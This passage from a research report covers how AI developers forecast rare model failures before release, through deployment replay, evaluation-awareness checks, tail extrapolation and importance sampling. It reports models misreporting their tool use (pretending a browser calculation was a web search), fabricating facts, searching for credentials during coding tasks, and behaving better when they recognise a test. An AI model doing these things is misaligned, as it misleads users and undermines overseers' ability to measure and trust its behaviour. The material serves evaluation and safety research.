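The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the nine categories and three releases, 13 failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did for 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the scores showed no change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times.

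The simulation tended to underestimate the size of changes. The rate of hateful content rose by a factor of 3.3 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, fell by a factor of 2.1 with GPT-5.2, and rose by a factor of 2.2 with GPT-5.4. The simulation got the direction right each time, but its factors were 1.7, 1.4 and 1.8. Some of the correct directions are based on very few cases. The simulated extremism rate rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 turns before GPT-5.4, a difference of about one reply in a sample of 200,000 turns.

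Most of the 60 forecasts, one for each combination of category and release, fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5×. This error is the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast. The table shows six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000 turns.

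| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of simulation | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
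| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Over 10 million turns, the forecast rate would produce 170 cases, while the actual rate would produce 3,520. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

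For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that each category's rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation's forecasts were within a factor of 2 for 15 of the 20 categories and within a factor of 4 for all but calculator hacking. The no-change assumption was within a factor of 2 for 13 categories, and its largest error was 5.1×. Both had a median error of 1.5×. The correlation between forecast and actual rates doesn't separate the methods either. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale for all 60 pairs, but for GPT-5.4 alone it is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others under every model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well.

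The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, and in 3 of the other 9. OpenAI emphasizes the 11 categories because large changes matter most for a release decision. But assuming no change produces an error equal to the size of the change, so these are the categories where that assumption did badly. A developer can't tell before release which categories they will be.

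The comparison also can't reveal errors that the grader makes in both samples. The same grader labelled the simulated and real replies, so an accurate forecast predicts how often the grader will flag replies, which may differ from how often the model fails. If a category has 12 flags per 100,000 turns and the grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 acceptable replies, about ten of the 12 flags are false alarms, but the forecast could still match the observed flag rate exactly.

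### The registered tests

Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses, forecasts and statistical tests. They predicted the simulation would beat both simpler forecasts and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur above a stated rate.

They scored each forecast by its *negative log-likelihood*, which is lower when the forecast made the observed result more probable. If p is the forecast rate and q the observed rate, the score per turn is

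−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

On average, a forecaster gets the best score by stating the true rate. For rare failures, the penalty above a perfect forecast's score is approximately

q ln(q/p) − q + p

This penalty grows with both the failure rate and the multiplicative error. The simulation received a larger penalty for its 2.5× error on fabricated facts than for its 21× error on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts were nine times as common.

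The researchers averaged the difference between two methods' scores over categories and applied a *sign-flip test*. If neither method is better, each category's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. With nine categories, there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign the signs. The p-value is the share of these assignments whose average favours the simulation at least as much as the observed average does.

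The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The test therefore did not support the main registered hypothesis. It is also only weak evidence that the simulation is worse, because the average depends heavily on a few common categories, and leaving out fabricated facts alone would give the simulation the better average.

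The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than those based on the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047, or 24 of the 512 sign patterns). Nearly all of the advantage came from three categories. In one of them, non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had passed every difficult prompt, so the fitted line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

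The registration history weakens this second result. The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they registered new forecasts with the same categories, hypotheses and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. They then found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. They had calculated the difficult-prompt forecasts incorrectly, and had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

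| Forecasts | Wins against no change | p | Wins against difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say the last result is not confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions and for making corrections that hurt their own method. Still, only the forecasts in the first row existed when OpenAI released the model, and they did not convincingly beat either alternative.

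The pre-release forecasts also look worse at predicting the direction of change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives replay estimates for the same kinds of disallowed content. Of the nine categories that the difficult prompts cover, the next table shows the four in which the actual rate then changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Each entry gives the rate per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2, then for GPT-5.4.

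| Category | System card | Amended simulation | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0 → 0.9 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Hate | 27.1 → 20.1 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 5.0 | 7.3 → 7.9 | 7.2 → 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 19.8 → 22.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |

The card's figures predict the wrong direction of change in three of the four categories, while the amended simulation gets none wrong. Using the card's predictions would reduce the number of large changes forecast in the right direction from 12 of 13 to 9 of 13. This suggests that the good directional record depends on improvements made after the release. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI changed its measurements between the two documents, as the different GPT-5.2 rates for hate show. The card also presented the replay as a pilot meant mainly to catch very large increases.

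### Simulated environment or shifted traffic

A replay can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4, once they had it. Writing r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, and r(5.4) for the actual rate, the forecast error splits into two factors:

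r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right compares old and new traffic in the same simulated environment. The second compares the simulated and real environments on the same traffic. If one is above 1 and the other below, they partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5×, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21× error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves real users, and they have since corrected this.

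This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But all four models were chat models from one series, released within seven months. A new product or capability could change the traffic much more, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work in that case.

Traffic also changes while a model is in use. In the median category, failure rates varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt (OpenAI's standing instructions to the model) may partly explain this. The researchers sampled from a long period to cover seasonal variation, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

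Comparing two simulations cancels errors that affect both models equally. Simulations underestimated the rate of harassment for both GPT-5.2 (37.6 per 100,000 against an actual 56.0) and GPT-5.4 (36.5 against 63.4). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore forecasts changes by simulating both the new model and its predecessor on the predecessor's traffic. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. It tested each category at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

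The simulated environment had improved by then. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2×, and most of the larger errors were in rare categories where chance could explain them. But the improvements had changed the measurements so much that OpenAI could no longer fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. A developer that wants a track record for its forecasts has to keep the old version of the simulation and its graders running until the actual outcomes are known.

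### The rarest failure the audit could find

The third registered hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of turns. That figure comes from the sample size. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least 10 times in the production sample, and that there were at most 10 such behaviours. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, each could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The threshold is the smallest rate θ for which

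P(fewer than 10 cases in N turns) ≤ 0.05/10

A behaviour with an expected count of 20 has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. For N = 700,000, the threshold θ is therefore 20/700,000, or 0.00286%. The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new behaviour, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But at 10 million turns a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would still occur about 286 times daily.

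This threshold applies to the audit after release. By the same rule, a simulation with 200,000 turns could rule out only new behaviours with rates above 0.01%. OpenAI also says it doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The next section covers other methods for estimating rarer failures.

Little evidence supports the assumption that the audit will catch everything that appears 10 times. The researchers knew of only one significant new misbehaviour in this traffic, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have found it before release, but they ran this check after release, and the behaviour was fairly common.

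### When a model recognises a test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will have a lower failure rate in testing than in use. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the prompts it takes for real use and 0.2% of the prompts it recognises as tests. The measured rate is 0.8% if it recognises a quarter of the test prompts, and 0.2% if it recognises all of them. Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't reduce this bias.

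Replayed conversations look much less like tests, because real users wrote the prompts. Williams and colleagues compared them with real traffic and six groups of conventional tests. GPT-5.2 was both the model under test and, in separate calls, the detector.

| Sign of recognition | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, when asked, labels the transcript a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
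| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Model's reasoning considers graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of its mistakes on real traffic involved people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

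These results remove a large source of bias for ordinary chat, but they are averages over all conversations. Failures occur in a small fraction of turns, so a model could recognise the few replayed conversations that tempt it to misbehave, and the average would not change much. Two of the three measures also depend on the model writing down its suspicions.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

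A chat reply may depend only on the conversation, but a coding agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other services, often hundreds of times in one task. An evaluator usually can't restore all the files and services to their earlier state. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tool responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, all with a full record of the code. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of tasks that GPT-5.4 had carried out, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator could look up what had happened in the original task, including any service failures, and could run commands in a copy of the code from that time. It also had a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

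To measure realism, the researchers showed another GPT-5.4 model, the judge, a real and a simulated version of the same turn and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the two apart. The researchers had refined the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, and a different judge might still find cues that this one missed.

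A more direct check is to compare the simulation's failure rates with known ones. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in the real traffic, just about within the error bars. Neither result shows how accurately the method forecasts a new coding model's failures after release.

OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on staff coding tasks, mentioned earlier, was also a replay. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. If flags are independent, the difference of 39 is almost four times its standard error of about 10, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Although Astra received fewer flags overall, it was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

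The models are more likely to have recognized the test here than in the chat study. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated far more often than the original traffic did. Sol's reasoning showed it in 2.8% of the tasks, less than a third of Astra's rate. The judge picked Astra's simulated version over the real one 42.6% of the time, so it could sometimes tell them apart. According to OpenAI, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags on the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness. That makes it less likely that recognition explains the improvement, but the models may have recognized the test without writing it down.

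### Replay by outsiders

An outside auditor has no access to a company's conversations but can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower failure rate 64% of the time, which is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing between them.

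*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. On a log scale, the correlation between WildChat forecasts and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. WildChat revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although no earlier model had shown it. By the rule of three, the paper's sample of 100,000 replies could detect failures down to about 0.003%, which coincidentally matches the threshold for the audit of GPT-5.4.

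Public conversations predict agentic failures poorly. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most relevant to agents as for the rest, a statistically significant difference. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for all misalignment categories, so they probably averaged the two figures differently. Both figures come from ChatGPT traffic, and nobody has validated WildChat against coding-agent traffic.

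Graders use a model's private reasoning to judge whether it meant to deceive, but outsiders usually can't see that reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from 3.6× to 4.0×. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled.

Public prompts also let an auditor compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned responses. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates artificial scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). GPT-5.4 may be biased towards other OpenAI models, and the second judge the researchers tried was also from OpenAI. The agreement with Petri supports the ranking, but the study had no production data from companies other than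 OpenAI, so it could not test whether the failure rates for those companies' models were accurate.

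## Failures too rare to appear in the tests

To show by counting, with 95% confidence, that a model fails on fewer than one task in a million, an evaluator needs about three million tests with no failures (the rule of three), or about 4.7 million with one failure. In the five-task example, a failure rate of one in a million would mean ten failures a day, but the 2,070 tests would have had only a 0.2% chance of including at least one. Replaying real conversations doesn't reduce the number of tests needed, and OpenAI's replays can measure rates only down to about 1 in 200,000 messages.

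Measuring a rare failure rate takes more tests than setting an upper limit on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error one-tenth of that rate, takes about ten million tests. A rate of one in a million would take 100 million. A grader that wrongly flags just one acceptable reply in 100,000 would still raise about 30 false alarms in three million tests, and people would have to check them all before they could conclude that the system hadn't failed.

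### What a clean record can prove

Software engineers ran into this limit decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer could conclude from a long test without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

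t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. For even odds of another billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, a model that has passed three million tests without a failure and will handle 10 million tasks a day has a 23% chance of getting through its first day without one.

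An observer with a strong prior needs fewer tests, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must already believe in the million hours before the test starts. Littlewood and Strigini look for other evidence that could justify such a belief and find little. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, the expected chance of success for the next one is only 11/12. Backup programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and a mathematical proof applies to a description of the system, not to the system in the world. Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

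Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for its first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement didn't help either. For six test programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach the required reliability would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

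Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be run quickly in testing. A program that handles one input a day but needs only a tenth of a second to process it would take 1.3 years to test. Chatbots are also easier to test than autopilots, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Three million short replies are less than a third of a day's traffic in the five-task example, so testing to a limit of one in a million is expensive but possible. Testing agentic tasks to that limit is much harder because each may take hours, and a limit of one in a billion would take three billion tests for any kind of task.

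### Extrapolating from near misses

Even when a test records no failures, some of its prompts may have had a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. The paper's method, developed mainly at Anthropic, measures it for each test prompt and uses the highest values to forecast how high it will be for the worst prompt in a much larger deployment.

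The method first turns each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p and can take any value. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has −1.53, and 50% has 0.37. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, shows that many distributions have similar upper tails. Jones and colleagues assume that the tail of ψ is of the most common type, in which the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls exponentially. If S(ψ) is that share, then for high scores

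ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Now let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest score among n prompts. Putting S = 1/n into the equation gives −ln n = aQ(n) + b, so

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

With M test prompts, the prompt ranked i-th gets an estimated share of i/(M + 1). To find a and b, the evaluator fits a straight line to the ten highest scores. The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign for b. Reversing the transformation turns the score Q(n) back into a probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

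In an invented example, an evaluator measures 1,000 prompts, and the ten highest elicitation probabilities are 2%, 1.2%, 0.7%, 0.6%, 0.45%, 0.35%, 0.3%, 0.27%, 0.23% and 0.2%. An ordinary test with one reply per prompt would probably find no failures, since these ten prompts together have only a 6% chance of producing one. Their scores run from −1.36 down to −1.83, and the fitted line has a = −4.91 and b = −13.59.

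| Prompts in deployment | Forecast score of the worst prompt | Forecast elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.89 | 8.7% |
| 100,000 | −0.42 | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 38% |

The same line also forecasts how many prompts are dangerous. Setting p to 50% gives about one prompt in 4.8 million, so a model that receives 10 million prompts a day would get about two that produce the failure at least half the time.

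With only ten points, the top one has a large influence on the forecast. If the riskiest test prompt had an elicitation probability of 4% instead of 2%, the forecast for a million prompts would rise from 38% to 60%.

The measurements can also take more computation than counting failures would. If a prompt produces a failure 0.2% of the time, an evaluator must sample about 5,000 replies to see ten failures. Doing that for 1,000 prompts takes five million replies. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes a single pass through the model. That measure misses every other way of wording the same harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also suggest stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the riskiest.

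### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts seeking harmful information about 19 dangerous substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. For each of four models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which assumes a bell curve for all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary prompts.

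| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts below the actual value | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the worst prompt | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Average error for the chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 orders of magnitude | 2.5 |

The line's forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The line errs on the side of caution, since it underestimates the probability less than half the time. The log-normal fit is clearly worse, particularly for safety, because it usually underestimates the risk.

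A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku measured probabilities by repeated sampling and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a telltale keyword. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about whether any prompt would draw a harmful reply in more than half of attempts. This experiment came closer to measuring what a developer wants to know, but it used only 10,000 prompts.

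Each of these deployments was at most 1,000 times as large as its test set, and its prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. A developer with a million test prompts and billions of real ones would extrapolate about as far, but prompts from real users don't come from a single source.

### A rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks

The forecast assumes that the riskiest prompts in deployment are more extreme versions of the riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose that, in the invented example, one real prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail 90% of the time. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 test prompts uses the trick. The evaluator would then forecast a failure rate of 8.7% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, when the actual rate is probably about 90%. At 10 million prompts a day, the trick alone would cause 900 failures a day.

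*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates this error from two others. The first is random noise in the highest test scores, which tends to make forecasts too high. The second is curvature: if the logarithm of the share doesn't fall in a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. A missing kind of prompt always lowers the forecast. Fitting a better curve to the same test scores can't correct this, because those scores may contain no information about the missing prompts.

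Schwarzer and Niekum checked the method on real user prompts from WildChat labeled "toxic". They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had found underestimates in only 34% of cases, but a model wrote each of their prompt sets from a single instruction. Those sets probably contain fewer rare kinds of prompt than real traffic does. For a deployed chatbot, the WildChat result is the better guide to the direction of the error, even though an offensive first word is a much simpler failure than the ones developers fear most.

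An evaluator can reduce the problem by looking for rare kinds of prompt before fitting the line, for example in user reports or in the findings of people who try to break the model. But if the evaluator adds these prompts to the test set, they need another source for how often such prompts occur in real use, because the line is fitted as if the test prompts were a random sample.

### Training models so that their failures are forecastable

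To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "fit" set and a large "deployment" set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the fit set and train the model to minimise the squared forecast error. This pulls the model's riskiest prompts towards the line.

A model could also satisfy this objective by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. In one experiment, the forecast error fell sharply but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method prevents this by ignoring any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk score.

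The main language-model experiment was a game in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a set of 44 prompts used to fit the forecast usually had none, while a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. Training on 33 passwords reduced the squared forecast error on seven new ones by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell nearly eightfold. Training the model simply to leak less, or correcting the original forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training reduced leaks by a similar amount.

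The second experiment used a simulated agent that had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping into traps. The new method did no better than ordinary training for higher rewards, with factors of 14 and 15 respectively. With a forecast correction added to both, the factors were 52 and 26.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose a gentler version for developers who want to change a model as little as possible. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by a factor of 1.8. It improved forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

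The method has several costs:

- The developer has to score deployment-sized sets of prompts during training, which is the work that forecasting was supposed to avoid. It pays off mainly if the developer later needs many forecasts from small test sets.
- Training can damage the model. In the first runs on WildChat prompts, the models' replies collapsed because the penalty for changing the model applied to the wrong word. Ordinary safety training with the same penalty had the same problem.
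- A model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, and its first run reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.44. With a revised version of the game, the factor was at least 131, but this mostly shows how strongly the result depends on the set-up. The approach is promising for failures that a developer can already score, but nobody has shown that it works for a leading model or for failures that take many steps.

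### Oversampling risky prompts

*Importance sampling* makes rare failures common in the test and then corrects for having done so. The evaluator draws prompts from a distribution Q that favours risky ones, instead of the real distribution P. If hᵢ is 1 when test i fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from k tests is

(1/k) Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] × hᵢ

This is the same reweighting that Pinterest applies to its samples of risky content.

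Suppose 0.1% of prompts are risky, the model fails on one in 1,000 of those, and it never fails on any other prompt. The overall failure rate is one in a million. If half of 100,000 tests use risky prompts, about 50 will fail, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002/100,000, which is again one in a million, with a standard error of about 14% of the estimate. Random sampling would need 50 million tests for the same precision.

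The method can miss failures outside the region it favours. Suppose the other prompts also fail once in a million times, so that the true rate is two in a million. The 50,000 tests of ordinary prompts have a 95% chance of showing no failures, in which case the evaluator will report half the true rate. If one test does fail, it gets a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to 21 in a million. The method is right on average, but its estimate is usually too low, and the evaluator can't tell this from the result.

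*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an early comparison of such methods. It tested how well they could estimate the rate at which random text leads a tiny language model, with one to four layers, to pick a particular next word or word fragment. Wu and Hilton used about four billion samples to establish the true rates, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but allowed each method only 65,536 model calls. Two kinds of importance sampling, which searched for texts more likely to produce the target, did better than two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity. The task is far simpler than predicting a chatbot's harmful replies, but the comparison showed, in a setting where the true rates were known, that it was possible to estimate rates well below what counting could detect with the same number of calls.

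Wu and Hilton still thought extrapolation was worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find a failure to count it, and a model might fail only on prompts that no search will find.

Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to capable models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came from a template with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method tests a batch of problems, shifts the sampling towards values that appeared in failures, and repeats. It also keeps drawing some problems from the original distribution, which stops any single failure from getting an enormous weight.

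In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling for the same precision. It also distinguished models that ordinary tests could not. On one template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.0614% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 0.0254%. These rates don't apply to single replies, because a failure meant that the majority of 16 or more replies was wrong. If the early batches contain no failures, the method has nothing to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study. The savings therefore apply to rare failures that are still common enough to find. To use the method on real prompts, an evaluator would first have to describe them by a short list of features, which is much harder than listing the numbers in a template.

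### Oversampling risky replies

The same idea works for the replies to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows why one reply per prompt is not enough. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

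To avoid sampling so many replies, Angell and colleagues build an unsafe copy of the model that produces harmful replies much more often. They do this by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, a technique called *activation steering*. They then weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy differs too much from the original, a few replies with huge weights dominate the estimate. The researchers limit this by blending the two models or by switching to the original after the first few words.

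The estimates mostly agreed with those from brute-force sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Five hundred replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method could therefore supply the elicitation probabilities used in Jones and colleagues' forecast, for any harmful reply instead of one fixed text.

Harmless-looking rephrasings of the same request also often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the riskiest of 25 rephrasings. Sampling 10,000 replies would be enough to check the second figure but not the first. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence that a request is safe.

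Angell and colleagues then accurately predicted the highest risk among unseen prompts. But they made the unseen set by randomly dividing 7,725 rephrasings of 309 requests, so most requests probably had versions in both the test set and the unseen set. The result is therefore little evidence that the predictions would be accurate for kinds of requests missing from the test set.

Outside auditors usually can't use this method, because steering requires access to a model's internals. It also counts the grader's false alarms as failures. And it deliberately produces many severe failures, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn may itself be dangerous. This is one reason they prefer to extrapolate. The danger is small for text that stays on a research computer and larger for an agent with real tools.

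### Reaching a rare failure in steps

*Multilevel splitting* replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. The evaluator tests a batch of prompts, keeps the 10% that come closest to a failure, and generates new prompts that are at least as close. After five rounds, the new prompts are closer to a failure than all but one in 100,000 ordinary prompts. If 20% of this final batch fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.2, or two in a million. The method needs a graded measure of closeness, so it doesn't work for failures that have no near misses.

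Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried splitting on the same kind of tiny models that Wu and Hilton used. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no failures and so estimated a rate of zero. Splitting, which they applied to the models' internal activity instead of the text, largely avoided this problem. It was usually the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods could do better because it tended to overestimate, which is the preferable error in a release decision.

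*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of splitting to models that testers can reach only through prompts and replies. It estimates how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce extremely long replies, in some cases from only 200 tests. Reply length is well suited to splitting because every reply has one and a long reply is a near miss for a longer one. However, the prompts were strings of word fragments that the researchers generated from random numbers, so Eshra and colleagues present their probabilities as a common measure for comparing models and caution against reading them as failure rates in deployment.

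## Carrying estimates over to a new model or setting

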